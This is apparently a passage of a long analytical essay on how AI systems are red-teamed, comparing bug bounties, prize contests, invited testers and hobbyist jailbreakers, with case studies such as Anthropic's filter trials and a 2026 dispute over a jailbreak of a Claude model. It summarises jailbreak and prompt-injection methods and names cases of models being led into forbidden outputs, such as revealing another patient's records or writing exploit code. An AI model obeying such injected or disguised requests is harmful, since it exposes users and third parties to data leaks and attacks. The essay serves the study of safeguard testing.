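The numbers are small, and Google's launch of a separate bounty for its cloud products in October 2024 may have drawn attention to the programme. But Wang and colleagues left out flaws found through special events and grants for top hunters, which probably made the increase look smaller than it was.

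Hunters who had taken part before the change found fewer flaws overall but more of the most valuable ones, so the money seems to have changed where they looked. The number of newcomers barely rose, but a small group of them were exceptionally productive.

This is about as close as the field evidence comes to changing what attackers want without changing the target. The higher reward apparently worked by redirecting people who were already skilled and attracting a few more. A company can redirect salaried testers by asking them to work on its most sensitive systems. It can't get the productive newcomers that way, although it might be able to hire them.

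Hunters can also sell a flaw elsewhere. Wang and colleagues mention brokers who buy flaws and may resell them to people who intend to exploit them. A flaw could therefore reach the system's owner or a criminal, depending on who pays more or is easier to deal with. Maillart and colleagues recommend making payment simple and predictable, partly to reduce the temptation to sell elsewhere.

### Off limits at OpenAI

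On July 25, 2026, three hackers from the security company Hacktron got into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and, through those accounts, into OpenAI's internal code. In *Hacking OpenAI*, rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026) write that they began with the company's public help forum. People could log in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts, so the hackers suspected that controlling the forum would get them into other services.

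The forum ran on Discourse, another company's software. A flaw in the way it processed images let the hackers run their own code on the forum's server, and a mistake in OpenAI's login system then let them into employees' accounts. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, helped them by finding that an image-processing library lacked some security fixes. They reached OpenAI's code less than 72 hours after the first discovery. To prove they had access without reading anything secret, they proposed a harmless change to the code and then stopped. OpenAI fixed its part of the problem about 14 hours after the first report and later paid them $6,500.

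OpenAI also pointed out that its bounty rules excluded testing the forum. The award was for the flaw on OpenAI's side, not for what the hackers did to Discourse. The rule may be reasonable, since a company can't freely invite people to attack servers that another company runs. But it would have kept hunters who obeyed it from following this route, while a criminal would have ignored it. Hunters take these limits seriously. When they rated what matters in choosing a programme, they put its scope (what they may attack) above the expected reward.

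As in the Instagram case, the vulnerability was in ordinary software around the AI, so a contest to make ChatGPT say forbidden things would not have found it.

The bounty came to a little over $2,000 per person, which can't have been much of an incentive. Hacktron sells security services, and in its account of the attack it invites companies with similar software to get in touch, so publicity was probably worth more to it than the payment. The size of a bounty is therefore an unreliable guide to how motivated the hunters are.

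OpenAI has since raised its bounties. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reported in November that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws had more than quadrupled on average. An exceptional critical flaw can now earn a base payment of up to $100,000, and bonuses can bring the total to $172,000. OpenAI promised to top up bounties from the previous 30 days, so Hacktron's September award did not qualify.

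Google's experience suggests that the new prices will change where skilled hunters look more than how many flaws they report. OpenAI is also setting aside bonuses for testing newly launched features, which makes sense if hunters find most flaws soon after a launch. The evidence is more mixed on its new loyalty scheme, which pays larger bonuses to people in higher tiers. Maillart and colleagues advise companies to spend on recruiting new hunters rather than on keeping successful ones, but Google's existing hunters responded well to higher rewards. None of these incentives helps to test attack routes that the rules put off limits.

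### Five hundred people and one automated search

Prize competitions apply the same idea to AI models over a fixed period. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, including the two against prompt injection that they broke with an automated search. The designers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12. The researchers used several kinds of attack and raised the rates above 90% for most of the defences.

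They also held a public competition with more than 500 entrants. In each challenge, an AI agent (a model that can take actions such as sending messages) worked on a simulated task for a user. The entrant wrote a prompt injection to make the agent do something else. The competition used ten models and five defences, but entrants saw false names for the models and didn't know whether a defence was in place.

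Prizes ranged from $8,000 for first place to $250 for seventh, with another $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge. Scores also depended on length. A competitor who had broken a challenge therefore had a reason to keep shortening the attack, while a thief would have used it straight away. The organisers wanted people to keep inventing attacks, but some of the effort probably went into shortening ones that already worked.

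The competition and the automated search had 29 scenarios in common, each pairing a defence with a particular model. The results were as follows.

- At least one person succeeded in every scenario, so the entrants as a group scored 100%.
- The search succeeded in 69%, or 20 of the 29.
- Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%.
- The other two each did worse than the search.

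The 100% score reflects a crowd's many separate attempts, compared with a single run of a program. Usually fewer than 500 people tried a given scenario, but that is still many more attempts than the search had. It had one run per scenario, of up to 800 queries, and usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. Its results also varied a lot from run to run, and Nasr and colleagues expect that several runs would do much better. If a second run had an independent 69% chance in each scenario, the two together would succeed in about 90%. The gain would be smaller if the nine scenarios that the search failed were harder than the rest.

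In other respects the comparison favoured the program. After each attempt, the program received the agent's response and another model's score, from 1 to 10, for how close the attempt had come to succeeding. The human competitors had more limited feedback. They also didn't spend equal effort on every scenario, as Nasr and colleagues point out, so 75% may underestimate what the best competitor could have done.

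The best individual beat the search program by only about two scenarios and was the best of only three, so this is weak evidence that a skilled person beats the program. The evidence that a crowd achieves more than any of its members is much stronger, because the entrants together broke every scenario and nobody did so alone.

Success rates per attempt look very different. Against the defence that marks trusted text, 43.7% of submissions succeeded when the model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 0.4% succeeded when it was GPT-5 Mini on its low reasoning setting. For several models, submissions succeeded more often with this defence than without it. With no defence, for example, 28.8% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is probably because people of different skill submitted different numbers of attempts to the two challenges, not because the defence helped the attackers.

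### Sixty-two thousand successes

The AI security company Gray Swan ran a larger contest in March and April 2025, with the UK AI Security Institute and several leading AI companies among its sponsors. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 by attacking agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated settings. In one example, an attacker got a medical assistant to reveal another patient's records.

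Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. Even at that rate, they got every model to produce every kind of forbidden behaviour in the contest. Attacks hidden in material the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed into the chat. A red team that tests only the chat window would miss the more successful kind of attack.

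Many of the 62,000 successful attacks were variations on the same ideas. Some were templates in which an attacker only had to change the harmful request. One template worked for 58% of the forbidden behaviours on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B. Attacks that beat the most robust models also tended to beat weaker ones, and models from the same developer had similar weaknesses.

The organisers then selected 4,700 attacks and replayed them against 19 models. Two of these models hadn't been in the contest, and the attacks worked on them too. With one attempt at each forbidden behaviour, the attacks succeeded on 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model. With ten attempts, they succeeded on nearly all of the behaviours for most models.

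The prizes help explain the repetition. Some rewarded total successes and others rewarded speed, so competitors with a working template had good reason to use it everywhere, although prizes for being first to break a target encouraged them to look for something new. Anthropic's crowdworkers had reused templates for a similar reason. A malicious attacker would do so too, since a method that works on one account may work on thousands. A contest that pays for volume may therefore resemble real crime quite closely, but it is an inefficient way to find every flaw.

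### How much numbers can explain

Suppose each attacker has a 2% chance of finding a particular flaw, independently of the others. Each then has a 0.98 chance of missing it. The chance that two attackers both miss it is 0.98 × 0.98, and the chance that *n* attackers all miss it is 0.98ⁿ. The chance that at least one finds it is therefore 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

| Number of attackers | Chance that someone finds the flaw |
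|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 100 | 87% |
| 500 | more than 99.99% |

If each person has a 2% chance of finding this flaw, a red team of 20 would probably miss it and a crowd of 500 would almost certainly find it, even if everyone in both groups had the same motive. To match the crowd, each of the 20 would need a 40% chance. So when the public breaks a system that a small red team had passed, the difference in group size could explain the result without any difference in motive.

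The calculation assumes that attackers are independent, and real attackers often aren't. Suppose the 500 people form ten groups of 50, and everyone in a group reads the same forum and tries the same things. They then amount to ten attackers, with a combined chance of only 18% of finding the flaw. The Gray Swan templates and the interviews with bounty hunters suggest that something like this happens. Nearly all the hunters interviewed described a community that often shares information, and one said that when someone publishes a successful attack, everybody tries it on other companies. But sharing may also make each person better at finding flaws, which the calculation leaves out.

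Flaws also differ in difficulty. An average chance of 2% could mean that each attacker has a 4% chance of finding any one of half the flaws and no chance of finding the rest. Twenty attackers would then find about 28% of all the flaws, close to the 33% in the simple calculation. But 500 attackers would find only 50%, and adding thousands more people with the same methods wouldn't help. The browser data fit this pattern fairly well, since several people find some flaws within days while other flaws stay hidden. A large crowd's failure to break a system is therefore weaker evidence of safety than the simple calculation implies.

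Attackers also differ in how far they get. In September 2025 HackerOne and Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking contests, held a ten-day competition with 11 challenges against AI systems. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that 217 of the 504 registered entrants solved at least one challenge. About 98% of those 217 solved the introductory challenge, but only 34% solved the last one, which took several steps to get at private performance reviews.

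Nearly all the entrants who solved the last challenge also did well on the others. Of the 124 entrants who solved at least ten challenges, 73 solved the last one. Of the 93 who solved fewer than ten, about half tried it and only one succeeded. If these rates held for other entrants and their results were independent, a group of about 80 weaker entrants would have the same chance of at least one of them solving it as a single stronger entrant.

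The calculation holds for a crowd recruited at random even if skill varies, because only the average chance matters. But differences in skill matter a great deal when choosing a red team, because a small team can match a large crowd if the employer knows whom to hire. If the 2% average comes from one person in 25 having a 50% chance of finding the flaw and the rest having none, then 500 random people will almost certainly find it, but so will 20 people chosen from the skilled group.

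It is hard to know this in advance. Bozdemir and colleagues sorted entrants after the contest, by their results in it. One solution is to find people through a contest or bounty and then hire them, as Uber did with the bounty it launched in 2016. Maillart and colleagues warn that this could discourage hunters who don't expect a job offer, and so shrink the crowd the company recruits from.

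## What happens when a system that withstood invited testers meets everyone else?

Anthropic tested a new defence against two groups of attackers and published both results in February 2025. People it had invited found no universal jailbreak in two months. Members of the public then found one in a week. The gap is smaller than it looks, and the two trials differed in much more than who took part, so the results don't establish that an open crowd finds what selected testers miss.

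### Two trials of one defence

The defence was a pair of filters called Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues describe in their 2025 paper of the same name. They wrote rules about permitted and forbidden content, then used a language model to generate many example requests and replies from those rules. They trained both filters on these examples. One reads what the user types, and the other reads Claude's reply as it appears and cuts it off if necessary.

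Anthropic ran the first trial as a bug bounty through HackerOne. It chose 405 people from 800 applicants, based on their experience, free time and ethical judgment, and about 183 of them actively participated. They had to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To count as universal, a jailbreak had to get answers to all ten, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. A report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many questions the model answered, and Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total.

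None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, and only nine succeeded on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report succeeded on more than five. Even the best reports succeeded partly because of how they were scored. Testers reworded questions until they were nearly harmless, or got very long answers that scored points for their length. These tactics made sense for people whose pay depended on the score, but they wouldn't help anyone trying to make a weapon.

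One report did seem to contain a universal jailbreak. The researchers traced it to a programming mistake that let the system send up to 128 more tokens (roughly 100 words) after the output filter had flagged the response. They didn't count it because the filter had worked and the fault lay in the code around it, although an attacker who wanted the answers would still have considered it a success.

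The second trial was a public demo from February 3 to 10, 2025. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. They faced eight questions about chemical weapons, one at each level. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two days. Anthropic judged that only one had a universal jailbreak. It considered another entrant's jailbreak borderline because the entrant had to supply parts of the last answer and change the method considerably for some other questions. The remaining two used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.

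### Could the difference be luck?

If the invited testers found universal jailbreaks at the public's rate of one per 3,700 hours, they would find an average of 3,000 ÷ 3,700 = 0.81 in 3,000 hours. If finds are rare and independent, the chance that they would find none is e^−0.81, or about 44%, even if they were as good as the public.

The 3,000-hour figure is cautious. Sharma and colleagues' central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The chance of finding nothing falls to about 28% at 4,720 hours and about 13% at 7,417 hours, which is still too high to rule out luck.

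A rate based on a single find is very uncertain. But if every hour in the two trials had the same chance of producing that find, it would fall in the demo 55% of the time, because the public supplied 3,700 of the 6,700 hours.

The gap is harder to attribute to chance if all four successful entrants count. At four successes per 3,700 hours, the chance of none in 3,000 hours is about 4%. But two of the four used several jailbreaks, and the invited trial required a single jailbreak that worked on every question. If only the universal jailbreak and the borderline one count, the chance of none rises to about 20%.

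All of these figures weight every hour of attack equally. That is probably wrong, because attackers learn from failed attempts, and the four successful entrants all finished near the end of the week. The invited testers had more time to learn, averaging at least 16 hours each compared with 11 for the public.

### What else differed

The two groups were not attacking quite the same thing, and the organisers judged and paid them differently.

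| | Invited trial | Public demo |
|---|---|---|
| People counted | 183 | 339 |
| Duration | Two months | One week |
| Filters | Prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic | Apparently a later version that refused far less |
| Questions | Ten, on four types of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | Usually one retry after the first submission | Automatic grader |
| Money | Up to $15,000 a report, with part payment for partial success | $10,000 and $20,000 for the first to succeed |

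The filters may matter most. A filter that blocks nearly half of all ordinary messages is useless in a product, but it is also hard for an attacker to get past. By the time of the demo, Anthropic had developed filters that raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, and it presumably used something close to these. Sharma and colleagues found that an improved version stopped more of the first trial's attacks than the prototype had. However, the testers had written those attacks against the prototype, so this test didn't show how the new version would handle attacks adapted to it.

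The public also had better feedback, because an entrant could submit an answer to the automatic grader, learn whether it passed, and adjust the attack. Anthropic points out that a real attacker could check an answer only by following its instructions, which is far slower. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could investigate people who repeatedly set them off and fix any weakness they found.

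The prizes may also have had some effect. An invited tester could collect money for answering six questions and stop there, while someone stuck on the seventh level of the demo had earned nothing. But Anthropic didn't announce the demo's prizes until the third day, so the early entrants began without a promise of payment.

The demo also had the advantage of more participants, although the counts aren't strictly comparable. The 339 seem to be those who passed the first level, while the 183 had each sent at least 15 messages and triggered the filters at least three times.

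As far as anyone knows, nobody in either group wanted a chemical weapon. The invited testers were paid by result, and the public included both people paid by result and self-motivated attackers. Even a large and certain gap between the groups would therefore only show a difference between two ways of recruiting people who meant no harm.

### The next generation of filters

Anthropic kept testing and rebuilding its filters. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four systems in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, again using paid testers who tried to get answers to eight questions about weapons. The researchers counted a flaw as high-risk if one attack got more than five answers with half the detail of an unguarded model's.

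| System | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One filter that reads both sides | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheap filter, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The first system in the table had the same basic design as the filters in the 2025 trials. This time, testers working under much the same rules as the invited group found four universal jailbreaks, which they reported took an average of 27 hours each. So paid testers could find weaknesses in this design, and their failure in the first trial can't have been because only the public was capable of finding them.

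The attacks worked by scattering a forbidden request among harmless material or by getting Claude to disguise its answer from the output filter. Anthropic responded with a filter that checks each reply together with the request that produced it.

Disguising a request can also hurt the attacker by making the model's answers less accurate. When the researchers used two of these techniques on difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. This matters more to a malicious attacker, who needs a correct answer, than to a contest entrant, who needs only enough of the right details to satisfy a grader.

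The third system produced the most informative result. Testers in the bounty found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 attempts, but experts working outside it found some, using automated tools and considerable effort. Here both groups faced the same filters. The experts presumably had more skill and certainly had better tools, so the bounty's result reflected its testers' skill and tools. There is no sign that the experts had any more desire to cause harm than the testers did.

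Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic reports that the system refuses only 0.05% of harmless requests and adds about 1% to computing costs, which makes it much more practical than the prototype. The evidence that it is also harder to break is encouraging but limited. If its testers had found universal jailbreaks at the same rate per attempt as testers of the first system in the table, there would have been about a 32% chance of finding none in 198,000 attempts.

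### Claude Fable 5 before launch

Similar filters were central to a larger dispute in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a few trusted organisations because it is good at hacking. When Fable's filters detect a risky request about cybersecurity, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

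Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had attacked these safeguards for thousands of hours in total. None found a universal jailbreak, but they did find narrower ones, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes.

The UK institute needed only a few hours to find a jailbreak that got Fable to answer single questions about attacking computers, including how to find and exploit vulnerabilities. After about two more days, it could sometimes get Fable to carry out several steps of an attack, though not a long attack from start to finish. The institute was still working on this when Fable went on sale.

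The firm Trajectory Labs found a way to make Opus 4.8, behind nearly the same filters, exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. The firm took five days to adapt the method to the launch version of the filters. Another firm, ALICE, couldn't complete any of the tasks it received, but it noticed that the filters inconsistently handled borderline requests that could serve either attack or defence.

Anthropic also ran two bounties with Gray Swan. In the public one, people made about 100,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 behind similar filters and found two jailbreaks, each of which worked on a single task. The private one, on Fable itself, received 2,000 submissions, none successful. Anthropic then continued it but paid testers by the hour, partly to keep them interested. Bounties seem to motivate people less when almost nobody expects to win one, which is a problem for any developer that wants to use them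 on its best-defended systems.

These testers worked mostly on tasks that Anthropic had chosen, such as writing ransomware or breaking into a target system. Unlike a malicious customer, bounty participants couldn't connect their own automated tools to the model, or back up and try another route once a filter had blocked them.

### The Amazon report

Researchers at Amazon found the bypass that caused the trouble. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that the researchers were stress-testing the newly released model and promptly told Anthropic about it. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and was among the first companies to receive the earlier Mythos model.

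Kahn (2026), writing in Fortune three days after the government acted, could not establish why Amazon had decided to test the safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, described the party that found the jailbreak as a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government. That description does not establish whether anyone at Anthropic had asked for the test.

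Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty and now runs Luta Security. In the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly listed vulnerabilities, and new code in which they had planted others. They gave this code to Mythos and Opus as well as Fable. A criminal gains nothing from finding a flaw in code that nobody uses, so the test looks like professional research into how well the safeguards worked.

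Fable refused when the researchers openly asked for a security review, but they bypassed the refusal by presenting the work as ordinary programming. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the model identified several vulnerabilities this way and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Moussouris instead says the researchers manually turned the model's output into scripts for testing repairs. The difference matters because Amazon's concerns centred on Fable's ability to write exploit demonstrations, according to people familiar with those concerns cited in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

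The people who found the weakness were probably assigned adversaries too, but they worked for another company and chose their own test. Their approach was also close to the borderline area where ALICE had seen inconsistent blocking before launch. The case therefore doesn't show malicious attackers finding something that hired testers had missed.

The bypass appeared within days, but that is weak evidence that the earlier testers were careless. Anthropic described Fable as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If just 100,000 of them had each spent an hour trying to get round its filters, they would have put in far more time than all the testers did before launch. Soon after the release, SecurityWeek reported another jailbreak claim, which Anthropic disputed.

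### From a phone call to an export ban

On June 11, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

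On June 12, the government told Anthropic to take Fable and Mythos down within 90 minutes. When Anthropic didn't, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either model without its approval. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned on July 1 with a new filter.

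The UK institute had found a partial bypass before launch, and its finding looks at least as serious as Amazon's. The institute got answers to plainly offensive questions, while the Amazon researchers got help that many security teams use every day. Yet Anthropic described the institute's result in the system card and launched the model, while Amazon's result led to the model's withdrawal three days after release. At least part of the difference must come from who reported each result and to whom. An adversary can have more influence because its chief executive talks to the Treasury Secretary, regardless of how well it probes.

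### Did the bypass matter?

Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused. Sacks considers a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon serious almost by definition. Axios quotes a source familiar with the government's thinking who accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or paused access. An official told Axios that the government didn't see other companies' models as national security threats, because none surpassed the level Mythos had set.

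Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. It tested other models on the vulnerabilities in the report, and several weaker ones found them too. Every model it tried, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic had said at launch that it expected people to find narrow jailbreaks. It argued that withdrawing a model whenever this happened would stop every leading developer from releasing anything.

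Moussouris went further and denied that the researchers had bypassed a safeguard. She argued that defenders need an AI that will repair faulty code and test the repair, and that no developer can remove that ability without making the model worse at defence. But Kahn notes that a model has to find a flaw before repairing it, so an attacker could use the same process to locate flaws.

Anthropic judged the seriousness of the matter by what the researchers had obtained, while the government was more worried about what lay behind the filter. Anthropic has the better case about what the researchers obtained, because its comparison with weaker models is direct evidence and the government published nothing to contradict it. Anthropic also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the same Commerce Department that imposed the ban, tested the old and new safeguards and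 agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

The second test is harder to settle. By Moussouris's account, the researchers used flaws that were already public or that they had planted themselves, so their results can't show whether the same method would have led Fable to an obscure flaw that only a Mythos-class model could find. If it would have, the government's concern was reasonable even though the report didn't prove it. Someone could have checked by trying the method on flaws that weaker models had failed to find.

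The order is also a poor measure of how dangerous the bypass was, because officials may have had other reasons for issuing it. Tom's Hardware cites a report that the White House acted partly because it suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials hadn't raised this when discussing the bypass. The company was suing the Pentagon at the time, although Sacks denied that earlier disputes had played any part in the order.

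Anthropic has since drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks, with help from Amazon and other companies. The draft bases the rating on how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, and how easy it is for them to use and to find. Anthropic says a jailbreak that adds nothing to widely available tools normally gets the lowest rating, however simple it is to use. The Amazon bypass would presumably get that rating. An agreed scale would have helped in June, but this one incorporates Anthropic's position in the dispute, and the government may not accept it for a model whose hidden abilities are the main worry.

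The new filter blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but Anthropic admits it also interrupts more harmless programming work. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris complains that the filter sends defenders to a weaker model while attackers carry on with other systems. Anthropic seems to have moved some way towards this view. It kept Fable 5's safeguards in Claude Opus 5 but began to permit work on vulnerabilities in source code, and it did the same with Claude Fable 5.1. Users of those models no longer need a bypass for much of what the Amazon researchers did.

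## What do unpaid jailbreakers find, and why do they do it?

Most of the testers described so far worked for someone or hoped to win money. But after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people began jailbreaking it without an invitation or a prize, and posted the results online. In December 2022 and January 2023, Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people who attacked language models, asking what they did and why.

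The researchers approached the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each to suggest others. The participants included machine learning engineers, professors, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. A few belonged to professional red teams. The interviews lasted nearly an hour on average, and the researchers asked participants to demonstrate an attack on a model.

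### Fun, worry and an audience

Most of the participants attacked models in their own time, mainly because they were curious or enjoyed it. One described wondering whether a model would do something and getting "trapped for an hour or two" trying to make it happen. Others made a game of it, with goals such as getting a model to explain how to raise the dead or to prescribe cannibalism as a cure. Most of these goals would not interest a criminal, but pursuing them tests whether a model can be talked out of its rules.

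Many participants were also worried about AI. One wanted to show that a model's defences fail against a clever opponent, so that nobody would believe OpenAI had the technology under control. Some had more practical reasons, such as keeping up with their field or getting hired. An audience mattered too, and one participant's ChatGPT joke reached about 100,000 people.

Several participants doubted that offensive language, which got most of the press coverage, was the most serious problem. They talked more about misinformation, automated hacking and attacks on any system that takes instructions in ordinary language. One explained prompt injection to someone who then used it to make a children's story website produce pictures of beheadings, so a harmless motive can evidently still lead to harm.

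Inie and colleagues describe the activity as non-malicious, but their method made that conclusion almost certain. They chose to study people who shared their jailbreaks openly, and they acknowledge that participants were unlikely to admit to anything illegal. Someone planning a fraud also has little reason to spend an hour on a video call with researchers. The interviews are good evidence of why those people attack models, but not of what share of all jailbreakers mean no harm.

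### Improvising together

Most participants who weren't professionals spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack. They worked by trial and error and stopped when the output seemed good enough. Most had no organised way of recording what they had tried, though many thought they should have one. The hobbyists often just wanted the model to follow their instructions, whereas the professionals were looking for ways it could fail.

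Hobbyists made up for some of this by sharing ideas on Twitter, Reddit, Discord and Slack, and they were careful to credit other people's work. One participant estimated that the active core on Twitter was about a dozen people, and compared their exchanges to improvised comedy, in which performers keep building on the same idea. Professionals copied the hobbyists. One red team had methods for attacking systems that output numbers, but when it moved on to language models, it started over with what Twitter users had been doing for months.

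From the interviews, the researchers identified 12 strategies and 35 more specific techniques, which they sorted into five categories.

| Category | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Language | Changes the form of the request, for instance by writing it as computer code |
| Rhetoric | Uses methods that also persuade people, such as asking for slightly more each time |
| Possible worlds | Describes a setting where different rules apply |
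| Fiction | Puts the request into a familiar genre or gives the model a role |
| Stratagems | Takes advantage of how models work, for instance by asking again because replies vary |

By the time Inie and colleagues published the study in January 2025, many of the techniques no longer worked on the most popular models, partly because jailbreakers had shared them where developers could read them. The broader strategies have stayed more relevant, and later researchers' classifications largely overlap with the study's. Prompt injection still worked in Gray Swan's 2025 contest, although one participant in the study had wondered whether it had lasted only from early to late 2022.

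### A year of forum prompts

Unlike the interviews, *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured how well jailbreaks worked, using prompts that people had posted online. The study collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets, covering December 2022 to December 2023.

The title comes from an early, much-copied jailbreak called DAN, which told ChatGPT to play a character free of OpenAI's rules. Shen and colleagues first found it on Reddit on January 8, 2023, and variants reached other forums about a month later. They sorted all the prompts into 131 groups by similarity of wording. Most groups were small, and on average two accounts shared their prompts over 42 days. Prompts in the largest groups came from 24 accounts and circulated for 208 days.

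The researchers tested five prompts from each of the 11 largest groups, combining every prompt with 390 questions that OpenAI's policies seemed to forbid and asking each question five times. Against the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT, the average prompt succeeded in 69% of attempts and the best in 99.8%.

The 69% figure makes the average jailbreak look more powerful than it was, because the model answered 41% of the questions without any jailbreak. Some questions were on subjects the model seldom refused to discuss, such as financial advice and political lobbying. On lobbying, the jailbreaks lowered the success rate from 97% to 90%. They made much more difference to questions about illegal activity, where the rate rose from 5% to 52% with the average prompt and to 100% with the best.

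A jailbreak's popularity was a poor guide to how well it worked. A random sample of 129 prompts from the smaller groups succeeded 64% of the time, almost as often as the widely shared ones, and 16 of the 129 worked more than 95% of the time. A developer that collected only widely shared jailbreaks would have missed these.

Publication didn't lead to quick fixes either. Five prompts worked more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of them had been online for over 240 days. The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 was hardly more resistant than the March version. But in the November 6 version, the average success rate of the widely shared prompts fell to 10%, and the success rate of the best fell to 48%.

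The November version seems to have become better at detecting the old jailbreak prompts, but not at identifying forbidden requests. It refused even to add one and one when the question came with an old jailbreak, and without a jailbreak it answered about as many forbidden questions as before. Small random changes to the wording raised the best prompt's success rate from 48% to 86%. A tester who replayed the published list in November 2023 would have found the model much safer, even though a forum user could still break it by changing a few words.

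### Newcomers and copyists

Forum posts don't show how much skill jailbreaking takes, because people who fail seldom post. *Don't Listen To Me* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) recruited 92 people and asked them to make GPT-3.5 write a believable fake news story. Half rated their knowledge of jailbreaking at five or less out of ten. Participants could try as often as they liked and leave whenever they wanted, but they couldn't discuss the task with one another. Each received a $15 gift card at the end.

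The participants were paid a flat fee to act as adversaries and were not hobbyists. Self-rated experts generally succeeded more often and got more detailed answers. Some novices failed completely, but many people with little experience succeeded. Half the participants could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts, but this made no statistically significant difference.

The novices and experts also worked differently. Of the 46 novices, 39 began by asking directly for the story, which never worked. Most of the experts instead imitated jailbreaks already in circulation, sometimes copying even the characters' names. The novices' prompts were more varied, possibly because the novices had seen fewer examples. Some novices claimed that the fake story would protect people, and everyone who tried this got at least one detailed answer. Yu and colleagues, who had already classified 448 jailbreaks from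 the internet, considered this approach new.

The experiment used a single request on an old model, and the same researchers found that misinformation was one of the easier things to obtain. But it shows that people can find a new kind of attack because someone told them to look for one. It also suggests that hiring only experienced jailbreakers has a weakness, since they may all have learned from the same forums. A few newcomers might fail more often but still find an attack the others wouldn't try.

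### Tactics from ordinary conversations

Many people who jailbreak chatbots never post about it. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) looked for them in two large collections of real chatbot conversations, where users hadn't been told to attack anything. Some of these users may have wanted to do harm. Unlike the interview study, this method could include such people even if they wouldn't volunteer, although it can't identify them.

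The researchers selected 16,854 prompts that had drawn a harmful reply from a model with light safety training, and used GPT-4 to list the tactics in each. Merging similar ones left 5,688 distinct tactics, including disguising a harmful request as humour. The average prompt combined about six tactics, compared with four or five in attacks generated by three automated methods. This comparison favours the users, because the researchers had already removed the prompts that failed. The total numbers of tactics can't be compared, because each automated method supplied only about 400 prompts.

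In a second, fairer test, the researchers gave a language model random selections of the users' tactics and had it rewrite 159 harmful requests. They compared the results with those of PAIR, an earlier program that keeps revising an attack in response to the target's replies. Against GPT-4, the two methods found a successful attack for 80% and 79% of requests.

The users' tactics had a clearer advantage when the goal was to find several different attacks on the same request. The researchers allowed 30 attempts and averaged the success rates for finding one, two, three, four and five distinct attacks. The program using the mined tactics scored 60%, compared with 45% for PAIR. The two programs also search in different ways, so the users' ideas may not explain the whole gap. But the result suggests that a large group of users adds more to the variety of attacks than to their strength, and that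 a tester can get this variety without sharing the users' motives.

### What a forum can do that one person can't

Once someone posts a jailbreak on a forum, thousands of people can use it without the skill needed to invent it. They can also change it, though many of these changes do nothing. When Yu and colleagues analyzed one of the most effective jailbreaks, they found that renaming its fictional AI made little difference, and many DAN variants differ in little more than the name. But after OpenAI's November update, minor changes in wording restored much of the jailbreak's effect.

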